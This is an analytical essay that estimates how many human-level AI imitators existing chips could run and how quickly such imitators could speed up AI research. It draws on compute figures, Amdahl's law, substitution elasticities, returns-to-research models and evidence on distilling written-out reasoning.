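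Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute implies that the same hardware could run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its 7 million digital workers are only 70 times as many. Part of that gap comes from working hours, since the 7 million work eight hours a day and the 100,000 run continuously. With equal hours, the difference is a little over twentyfold.

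Milkweed used similar evidence in *Compute as People* to argue that AI is still small, because the world has only enough chips to replace about 1% of knowledge workers even if language models could do every white-collar task tomorrow. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Amazon charged twice that for an hour on an H100, so one H100 does two hours of expert work every hour. Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people at once, and the world has about a billion knowledge workers.

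This comparison assumes that the billion people work around the clock. If they work eight hours a day, the chips match 24 million of them, or 2.4%. The stock of chips has also grown. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s in May 2026, which raises the share to 12%.

The estimate of half a chip-hour per hour of work could be too high or too low. AI companies' prices may include a profit, in which case less than $6 was spent on computing and the estimate is too high. But $12 is a high price for an hour on an H100, so the estimate could also be too low. If the company pays $3, then $6 covers two hours of chip time, and the 12% falls to 3%.

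More importantly, 1% of knowledge workers is about 10 million people, while the AI research workforce numbers in the tens of thousands at most. To speed up AI research, a company only needs to add substantially to that workforce. Milkweed's estimate is a good reason to expect a chip shortage if imitators have to automate the whole economy, but it is compatible with a very short plateau.

The most ambitious of these estimates comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Dean expects a leading company to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. His detailed table gives lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is 32 times human speed on his measure of human thought, ten words a second. These would be copies of a superintelligence, so they belong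 to the period after the plateau. For early 2027, when the scenario's AI is closer to a human-level imitator, Dean projects 300,000 copies at about 17 times human speed.

Both projections rely on a specialised chip that Dean expected the company to design for itself. His forecast of the total chip stock has been a little high so far. He expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI counted just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

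Participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, used four methods to estimate how many imitators could run in 2030, and got answers from 7,800 to 6 billion. For the lowest, they divided GPT-3's training compute by the compute it uses per token, which gives 900 billion, and assumed that this ratio would stay the same. But the ratio is three times the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on, so the method assumes that a model built in 2030 will be trained on no more tokens than GPT-3 was in 2020. For the highest, they multiplied OpenAI's output in 2024 by a 9,000-fold growth in compute and assumed that the compute needed per token would not rise. The other two methods, based on the brain and on chip specifications, gave between 20 and 225 million.

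The estimate includes only the compute that a single company would use for training, on the expectation that competitors would keep the rest. A reader thought this was far too low. A company whose AI can do any remote job can turn compute directly into revenue, so it can outbid almost everyone else for rented chips and use the profits to rent more. If two companies have such an AI, they will bid against each other, but the chips will end up running human-level AI whoever wins.

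To make the estimates easier to compare, the table converts each one into the hours of human work that one H100 does in an hour, then multiplies by You's figure of 20 million. The rows for GPT-3 and the brain assume that the chip reaches a tenth of its rated 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Basis of the estimate | Hours of work per H100-hour | Human-speed workers if every chip ran them |
|---|---|---|
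| devrandom: Llama 3 at 40 tokens a second | 50 | 1 billion |
| GPT-3's cost per token, at 10 tokens a second | 29 | 570 million |
| Dean: projection for early 2027 | 13 | 260 million |
| Epoch AI: GPT-5 | 5 | 100 million |
| Milkweed: METR's software tasks | 2 | 40 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure for the brain | 0.1 | 2 million |

Only the estimates from Epoch AI and Milkweed are based on what models actually used on timed tasks, and they differ by less than a factor of three. They deserve the most weight, though both rely on software tasks, where models are unusually strong.

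A single company may have enough chips to run many imitators, even though AI research also needs chips for experiments. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and OpenAI may have had slightly more. A company that set aside one million for imitators could run 5 million human-speed workers at Epoch AI's rate, or 100,000 at the rate for the brain. Either number is many times the leading companies' research staff. The number drops to about 1,000 only at the top of Carlsmith's range. A shortage of copies could therefore prolong the plateau only if an imitator needed much more compute than GPT-5 to do the same work.

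### Why speed costs more than copies

The 3D rule doesn't quite support Kosoy's expectation that the first human-level imitators would already be considerably faster than people. The rule gives the total number of tokens, and a company can't freely choose whether to divide them among many slow copies or a few fast ones.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.6 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 19 milliseconds to fetch 70 billion weights stored at one byte each. This limits a single copy of a model that size to about 50 tokens a second, however little arithmetic each token needs. But the chip can use each weight it fetches for many copies before fetching the next, which is known as batching. Forty copies that share a chip can each write about 50 tokens a second, for a total of 2,000, the throughput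 that devrandom assumed.

To make one copy faster, the company can divide the model among several chips, so that each fetches only part of the weights. With eight chips, fetching takes 2.4 milliseconds per token. But the chips also have to exchange results at every layer of the network. If there are 80 layers and the exchanges take 20 microseconds per layer, they add 1.6 milliseconds to every token. The copy then writes about 250 tokens a second, five times as many as before on eight times the hardware. With 64 chips it writes about 525, ten times as many as before. Adding more chips could not take it past 625, because the exchanges would still take 1.6 milliseconds per token.

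Dean worked through the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed for a model with 10 trillion weights on a thousand of his projected chips. If the company runs as many copies as the memory allows, it gets 440,000, each producing 45 tokens a second. If it prioritizes speed, it gets 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of about 15.

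Memory also limits the number of copies, because the chips have to store a record of what each copy has read and written. In Dean's example, the record takes about 25 gigabytes per copy for 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words. A researcher in the middle of a large project might need ten times as much. By the same arithmetic, the thousand chips would then hold about 44,000 copies. The number would fall less for models that store the record more compactly.

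Chips built for speed can run models much faster than an H100. When GPT-4 was new, OpenAI's service typically delivered 20 tokens a second or fewer, according to *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. By April 2024, an accelerator from the company Groq could run a single copy of a model with 70 billion weights at 300 tokens a second, devrandom reported. Cerebras, another chip maker, puts the memory on the processor. Its WSE-3 chip reads memory nearly 6,000 times as fast as an H100, but each one holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2 million to $3 million, so running a very large model on them is expensive.

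A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through 8.4 tokens a second, so a copy that writes 300 tokens a second works at about 36 times human speed. If the copy needs ten tokens for every one the person uses, it works at less than four times human speed, and a copy that writes 50 tokens a second would be slower than a person. Wordy reasoning therefore lowers both the number of copies a company can run and the speed of each. Adding chips can restore the number of copies but does little to speed each one up.

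A model can read much faster than it writes because it can process a whole document at once. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that a company would be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He noted that existing models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Fast reading also lets extra copies add a little speed. An imitator could split into ten copies, have each follow a different line of thought, then read all ten results almost instantly before splitting again. This helps only when the copies can try separate approaches to a problem.

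### Spending the surplus before the imitator arrives

These counts mostly assume that one imitator takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary language model of its day, perhaps with an allowance for generating more text. But a company with a lot of spare compute has a reason to use it before such an imitator exists, by amplifying a weaker model. It could, for instance, generate many answers and pick the best. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that AI will therefore start to contribute more to AI research than people do while each of its tokens is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. Davidson similarly expected that the first systems able to do every task would need so much compute that there would be fewer of them than human workers.

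Some people have since moved towards this view. OpenAI's o-series models, first released in late 2024, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. After seeing them, devrandom considered the million-copy scenario less likely, and wrote that there would be "much less overhang" if AI reaches human level with heavy running costs at first.

Suppose the first human-level imitator needs a thousand tokens for every one a person uses. The cluster that could have run 580,000 copies could then run only 580, before any allowance for poor chip use. If each copy has to write its thousand tokens one after another, it works at about a thirtieth of human speed, even at 300 tokens a second. Producing many of the tokens in parallel attempts would make each copy faster, but there would still be only 580 copies. The plateau would then begin with imitators that are both scarce and slow, which is what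 the critic thought it would take for it to last.

This might soon change. Milkweed points out that the price of text at GPT-4's level fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. Prices for the best available models have not fallen like this. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that each new model does more for about the same price. But on a plateau the best models hardly improve, so the relevant price is that of a fixed level of ability. Milkweed expects it to keep falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, chips that run 580 imitators at the start of the plateau could run 580,000 three years later.

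Past price cuts may be a poor guide, however, because they came partly from replacing large models with smaller ones that did the same work. A reply to *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a forum post about running costs, recommended training a big, slow model first and then distilling or compressing it, as the most reliable way to get a small, fast one. Users of GPT-3 were already doing something similar. They worked out a prompt on the 175-billion-weight version and then moved it to the smallest version that could handle it, which had fewer than a billion weights.

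That works for narrow tasks, but a model that does a researcher's whole job may be harder to shrink. If Kosoy is right that a learner must be large enough to represent a human mind, imitation may fail below a certain size. The number of imitators would then grow roughly as fast as the supply of chips, which tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If the supply kept tripling every year, 580 imitators would become about 16,000 in three years.

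## From fast copies to faster AI research

However many imitators a company runs, they end the plateau only if they help somebody find a better algorithm sooner than people would have alone. Kosoy's critic expected them to, and compared them to uploads. An upload is no cleverer than the original person, but it can run faster and in many copies. At 50 times human speed, a hundred uploaded AI researchers could each do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks.

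An imitator that does a researcher's job could help in the same way, but an upload has two advantages. The upload keeps the brain's way of learning, so it goes on picking up new ideas and skills through all ten of those years. Its owners might also work out how the brain learns by inspecting the upload as it runs on their computers. If Kosoy is right, an imitator reproduces the results of human learning without containing the method, so its owners would have to discover the method through ordinary research.

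Ordinary research may depend on a few exceptional people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum essay, similarly claims that small differences in ability matter enormously near the top of the human range. It argues that Einstein was only somewhat better at reasoning than the other leading physicists but achieved far more. Commenters replied that someone slightly ahead of everyone else will reach the available discoveries first, so Einstein's achievements are weak evidence of how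 much a little extra ability is worth.

If finding the better algorithm takes a researcher of Einstein's ability, a hundred thousand competent copies might not find it. The company would then do better to imitate its best researcher than its average one, provided it had enough of the best researcher's work to train on.

### The part of research that stays slow

Suppose that W years of research remain, at today's pace, before somebody finds the better algorithm. A share p of that time is labour, such as thinking, reading and writing code. During the rest, everyone is waiting for something that labour can't hurry, usually an experiment. If imitators do the labour s times as fast, the time left is

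W × ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

and research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With s = 50 and p = 0.5, research goes about twice as fast, so ten years of research take about five. If p is 0.9 instead, research goes about 8.5 times as fast, and ten years of it take about 14 months. The table shows how long ten years of research would take in other cases.

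| Share of the time that is labour | Labour 4 times as fast | Labour 50 times as fast | Labour takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 75% | 4.4 years | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 14 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 2.6 years | 3.6 months | 5 weeks |

The second column covers the possibility that a wordy imitator is only about four times as fast as a person. Extra copies can raise s above the speed of any single copy, but only on work they can divide. Sandberg's warning that extra people may not bring an insight any sooner also applies to copies.

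Once labour is 50 times as fast, speeding it up further hardly helps unless p is very high. The length of the plateau then depends mainly on how much of the elapsed time is spent waiting. If a researcher spends six hours coding while a two-day experiment runs, an imitator that does the coding in seven minutes won't get the experiment's result any sooner.

AI research involves a lot of experiments. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a released model. Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson name the compute needed for experiments as one of two bottlenecks on automated research. The other is that training a new system from scratch takes months. If a company needs five new generations of models to reach its goal and each takes three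 months to train, it will need at least 15 months, even if the research in between takes no time.

Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both bottlenecks. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the slow part of research can shrink too. In the 90% row of the table, experiments account for one year of the original ten. If the imitators first found a way to run the same experiments in half the time, the whole programme would take about eight months instead of 14. They could also run fewer experiments by checking code more carefully before a run, or by dropping ideas that a closer reading of old results ruled out.

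### When every chip is busy

One sceptic in an online argument about automated research denied that AI companies have any compute overhang to use for it. Their chips already run experiments day and night, so running imitators would leave fewer chips for experiments. The sceptic thought the companies lack compute for large experiments and senior researchers with the judgement to choose them. If they were short of competent engineers, they could have hired more. Tricks that work on a small model often fail on a large one, and those that do work may clash with others already built into the system. Ten times as many small experiments would therefore produce much less than ten times the progress. The sceptic expected AI that fell short of general intelligence to at most double the pace of research.

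The company can still have an overhang when all its chips are busy, because it can move some to more valuable work. Suppose it has a staff of 10,000 and a million chips, all running experiments. It moves 5% of the chips to running imitators, and so gives up 5% of its experiments. At Epoch AI's rate for GPT-5, those 50,000 chips would do the work of 250,000 people. At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, they would do the work of 5,000, which would still enlarge the workforce by half.

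An opponent of the sceptic made a similar calculation using early 2025 prices. Fifty copies of a leading model, each generating text a quarter of the time, would have cost around $400,000 a year, comparable to an AI researcher's salary. Giving one researcher 2,000 chips for experiments would have cost $35 million. The opponent also doubted that companies had all the engineers they wanted, since nobody could hire people who work for almost nothing, at ten times normal speed, around the clock.

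The sceptic's point about judgement applies mainly to systems that can write code but can't tell a good idea from a bad one. The sceptic accepted that an AI that could reliably pick out the best ideas could replace human thinking altogether. If a human-level imitator's abilities extend to AI research, it must have at least a competent researcher's judgement.

The point about compute is harder to answer. In the example, 10,000 people had 100 chips each for experiments. After the change, 260,000 people and imitators share 950,000 chips, fewer than four each, so they will have far more ideas than they can test. Dean forecasts that even in a scenario of extremely rapid progress, the leading company will give 35% of its compute to research experiments and 20% to generating training data, compared with 6% to running the AI researchers.

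### Whether thought can replace experiments

The four chips per researcher would matter less if careful thought could make up for missing experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers keep increasing output even when compute is fixed. If it is below 1, output approaches a ceiling, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra compute.

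Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that imitators could shorten the plateau.

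Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of a unit of compute fell. When they counted experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ dropped to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this estimate, a million imitators with no extra compute for experiments would not speed up research at all.

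Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much for research as for training. If the real ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumed ratio may also have been far off, since Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI used several times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

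Which version applies to the plateau depends on the algorithm researchers are looking for. If its advantages appear only in very large models, they will need very large experiments. If it works more like the brain, and Byrnes is right that such an algorithm could run on a single graphics chip, four chips per researcher might be plenty. The researchers would not know in advance which kind it was.

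### Returns to research effort

If the imitators make AI more efficient, the same chips can run more imitators, which can do more research. Writers call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion, because it would need no new chips.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation for how research improves algorithms:

rate of improvement = θ × Aᶠ × Eˡ

A is the quality of the algorithms, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent f says whether past improvements make the next one easier or harder to find, and l is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If thought can replace experiments, and the imitators can do everything a human researcher does, the loop runs away when

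r = l ÷ (1 − f) > 1

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose a company's imitators take one year to double that total. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, and the same chips now run four times as many imitators. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much work, but the workforce is four times as large, so it takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes about 17 months and the third takes two years, and the feedback loop keeps slowing.

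Forethought's Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in AI software that r could be high enough for the loop to run away. Whitfill and Wu agree that this is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop runs away only if f is above 1. But if f were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

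Even a runaway loop might leave AI on the plateau. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute imitators need, but under Kosoy's mechanism they don't make imitators more intelligent. Whitfill and Wu need an extra assumption to get from a growing number of AIs to more intelligent ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also allows for efficiency that accelerates while capability stays flat, for example when there is a hard ceiling on what models can do. A company in this position could have a rapidly growing number of competent researchers whose ability doesn't improve. It would reach the right-hand column of the table, where only experiments take time.

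However, ending the plateau takes just one discovery, and a moderate speed-up may be enough to reach it. If research became three times faster and soon stopped accelerating, a nine-year plateau would still shrink to three years. The value of r matters more afterwards, when the company has an algorithm that does get smarter as its software improves.

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If capability stops rising, human researchers can move to the tasks that AI can't do, but those tasks eventually limit research output. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one research task can make up for another. At that value, however many copies there are, the limit is a sixfold increase in output if AI does half the tasks and more than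 a 350-fold increase if it does 90%. If the tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold, as in Amdahl's law.

A self-sustaining explosion in this model requires a return above 1 for both capability progress and efficiency progress. Tadepalli estimated the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Of the uncertainty he could trace to individual inputs, most came from the speed of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

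The odds of a runaway explosion would be lower than 49% on a plateau. Tadepalli based the return for capability on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months. On an imitation plateau, by definition, that kind of growth has nearly stopped. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. It is therefore no reason to expect a runaway explosion among imitators that have stopped improving, though under the model they could still speed up research a great deal.

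### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help its own developers for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They took r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, to be about 1, because efficiency and research resources have both been roughly tripling every year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. AI's help would therefore have to double research effort with every 4.5-point gain, or raise it by about 15% per point.

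They compared the required gain of 15% per point with recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, 16 points would have made research about ten times as productive.

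The shortfall is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in resources, r would then be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of what research needs. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds in proportion to that share, making engineers four times as productive raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

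The authors expect the gain per point to keep rising, as it has before. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Their calculation also holds the supply of chips fixed, which would be unrealistic for a plateau that lasted years. Businesses would be paying for imitators, and AI companies would spend much of the money on more chips. This would relieve the shortage of experiments, but more slowly than new software could. New data centres could also meet resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

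### What AI has done for AI research so far

Most available measurements describe how much researchers use AI or how much they think it helps. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code an engineer merges per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures may be compatible, because if writing code took half of an engineer's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would require AI to speed up at least three quarters of their work.

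OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is some evidence against the sceptic's claim that chips already in use leave no compute for running AI researchers. OpenAI gave the coding models a larger share, presumably because it thought they were worth more than the experiments they displaced. OpenAI has not published the share, which is probably still small.

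A chart from an OpenAI report, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, shows the same growth per person. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) noted a steep rise in late July and guessed that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At the $6 an hour that Milkweed calculated from METR's tests, $600 would buy 100 hours of human work a day, as much as a dozen full-time assistants would do. If the agents were as useful as people, OpenAI's research staff would in effect have grown thirteenfold in six months. The chart can't show whether they were, because it measures only spending.

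Evidence about judgement is scarcer but bears more directly on whether imitators could find a new algorithm. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In the developers' own tests, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

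METR tested whether AI agents can make further progress on a well-explored problem on their own. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Two leading contributors' accounts, and a separate estimate by an AI model, suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to speed up training by another 1%. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $10,000 would pay for enough human work to make four or five 1% improvements.

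Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can reach apples only up to a certain height. It picks those very quickly, but after that, more robots of the same height don't help. A company might see a similar plateau in its research. The imitators would find every improvement that a competent researcher could have found but nobody had had time for. Research would speed up for a while, then slow again if the better algorithm was beyond such a researcher's reach.

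Cunningham and colleagues say a spurt can also end because some parts of the work have natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. And if AI can improve only one of two processes that a system needs, the other soon takes up most of the computing time. Suppose each process takes 50 hours of computing. Cutting one to an hour reduces the total from 100 hours to 51, and further work on it can save at most one more hour.

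The speed of AI progress therefore makes it hard to judge the strength of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI research to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case. AI research amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, because many people and a lot of money also drive it. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

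Forecasts of what follows automated research vary. In the *AI 2027* scenario, about a year passes between the full automation of coding and AI that is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. A threefold acceleration is small by the standards of *AI 2027*, but by Amdahl's formula, automating labour could produce it only if labour took up at least two thirds of research time.

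### Better at AI research, and at what else?

An AI that only got better at AI research would not be a superintelligence, so it would not end the interval. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research would produce this kind of AI, because researchers inside a data centre, human or artificial, can improve only what they can test. They would drive up test scores but have no way of knowing whether the next model was really better at running a company or designing a drone. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

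Reed thinks that AI, like people, gets good at what it practises. Programming is unusual because its written record is the work itself. For most other work, the record consists of descriptions and advice, and learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks simulation can't supply what is missing, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people respond to a real product or decision. He notes that even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on one popular test.

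Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility mathematically. They separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research, so they could accelerate without the broad ones. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration of both, although a system trying only to raise its test scores might happen to find a way for models to learn efficiently from new experience.

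An algorithm of that kind would end Kosoy's plateau and weaken Reed's argument. People can start a new job without a large record of successful examples, doing it badly at first and then improving. A system that learned as well as people do could acquire the missing skills by working, and many copies could pool what they learned. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such a system, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learner from a bad one.

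Reed's argument is about a data centre largely cut off from the economy, whereas on an imitation plateau, businesses already use imitators for most kinds of intellectual work. The companies that supply the imitators could see which of the imitators' decisions worked out, if customers agreed to share the results, and could try out a new learning algorithm on the same jobs. Reed's objection is stronger if the plateau is very short. If imitators found a promising algorithm within a few months of their arrival, most businesses would hardly have begun to use them, and the new system would still have to practise in the world, no faster than customers, courts and clinical trials respond.

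## Training on written-out streams of thought

Imitators might also end the plateau without discovering a new algorithm, by writing the stream-of-consciousness datasets that Kosoy's critic had in mind. Published work often omits the thinking that such datasets would record. For example, a mathematician may spend a month on a theorem and publish a four-page proof that leaves out three failed approaches.

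A stream-of-consciousness dataset would include the notebook. The critic thought any method of reasoning consists of habits of thought that someone could write out. Writing them out is an intellectual job like any other, so competent imitators should be able to do it soon after they become useful for automating human jobs.

Getting people to write out what they are thinking is slow and expensive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky works, tried to commission a dataset of written-out thoughts in its Visible Thoughts Project. Authors were to write interactive adventure stories and record their thinking as they wrote each passage. MIRI mainly wanted to make models easier to understand, though it thought the records might also make them more capable. It planned about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, with some 250 words of thought per step. That came to 30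 million words, or roughly 20 years of skilled writing, and MIRI offered $1.2 million for the work. The first partial story to meet its standard had 266 steps when MIRI shared it. MIRI closed the project in 2024. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the project had produced neither the dataset nor anyone who could build an organisation to make it, and that the field had moved on.

Thirty million words is about 40 million tokens, which a single H100 would generate in under six hours at devrandom's rate of 2,000 tokens a second. If only one record in a hundred were worth keeping, the chip would need 23 days. By the 3D rule, the cluster that trained an imitator could use it to generate as much text as it was trained on in a third of the training time. A company with spare compute could therefore easily produce enough text, but the next model also has to learn something from it.

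### One turn of the cycle

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described the general scheme, which he called iterated amplification and distillation. In his version, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for copies of the current model to answer, and the next model trains on the group's answers. He hoped this would produce very capable AI whose behaviour still derived from human judgement. The critic's version adds the group's reasoning to the training text.

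Suppose an imitator has to find errors in programs that train small models. Working alone for ten minutes on each program, it finds the error in 200 out of 1,000. Its owners then put twenty copies to work on each program for an hour. One copy divides the program into parts, the others examine a part each, and they compare notes. These teams find the error in 500 programs. The owners can test each repair by running the program, so they know which 500 records of the teams' work to keep. They have a copy condense each record into a single stream of thought and train a new model on the results. Working alone for ten minutes on each program, the new model finds 400 errors in a fresh set of 1,000 programs. Teams of twenty new copies find 650, and the owners use the records of their work to train a third model.

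The student never beats the team that taught it, but the next team will still have better members if the student retains part of the team's advantage, in this case 200 of the 300 extra errors. The cycle stalls when students retain nothing or when teamwork stops helping. Both of Kosoy's objections are reasons to expect students to retain little.

### A team may be too complicated to copy

Kosoy doubted that a learner could imitate an amplified group. In the debugging example, a learner just large enough to imitate one person can't imitate a team of twenty. It might succeed with twenty times the compute, but the owners could already run the original team on that hardware, so distillation would give them no more than speed alone.

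One reply is that what the team learns can be much simpler than the process of learning it. Twenty copies may need an hour to discover that a program fails because it reads its data in the wrong order. Next time, one copy can check the order in a minute. Most of the team's work was search, which the student can skip, just as people can learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took generations to develop. The critic similarly said that people summarise habits of thought when they can, and that the summaries take fewer steps.

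Written-out reasoning also makes the student's task easier, because the student can work from the question to the team's answer in written steps, each of which need be no harder than one member's thought. But writing out the steps takes more tokens per problem, which offsets part of the saving.

Kosoy's warning that some streams of thought can't be sped up still applies when a search leaves nothing to summarise. Suppose the team found an error only by trying 20,000 settings one after another, and the next program needs its own 20,000 trials. A model trained on the record of the first search would still have to run every trial in the second. The cycle should therefore work well on problems whose solutions have a lot in common, but do much less for problems that each need a fresh search.

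A milder version of this difficulty occurs in current practice. *MI-Distillation* (2026) notes that when a small model learns from a large model's reasoning, more detailed reasoning may carry more information but also be harder to learn.

### Copying the wording and missing the point

Kosoy's other objection is that imitation treats everything in the record as equally worth copying. In a record of 1,000 tokens, the writer's decision to abandon a failing approach might take up five. The other 995 include many choices that don't matter, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". A student that had learned the writer's phrasing but not when to give up would predict the record very well and then fail on the next problem. A student with limited capacity may use most of it to learn the wording.

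Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found something very similar in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models also closely matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before this training. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time.

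Broad imitation of ChatGPT's conversations had not improved the model's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues then trained the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test, and it reached 27, close to ChatGPT's score. They thought broad imitation had copied mostly ChatGPT's style partly because there was so little data, roughly a thousandth of what the models had originally learned from. The conversations also consisted largely of finished answers, so the experiment is better evidence about training on ordinary text than about training on written-out thought.

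But models can copy the form of thinking too. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a student model trained only on a teacher model's reasoning about how to summarise legal opinions. When asked for a summary, the student often kept reasoning instead of writing one. The researchers avoided this by including the usual request for a summary in the training examples.

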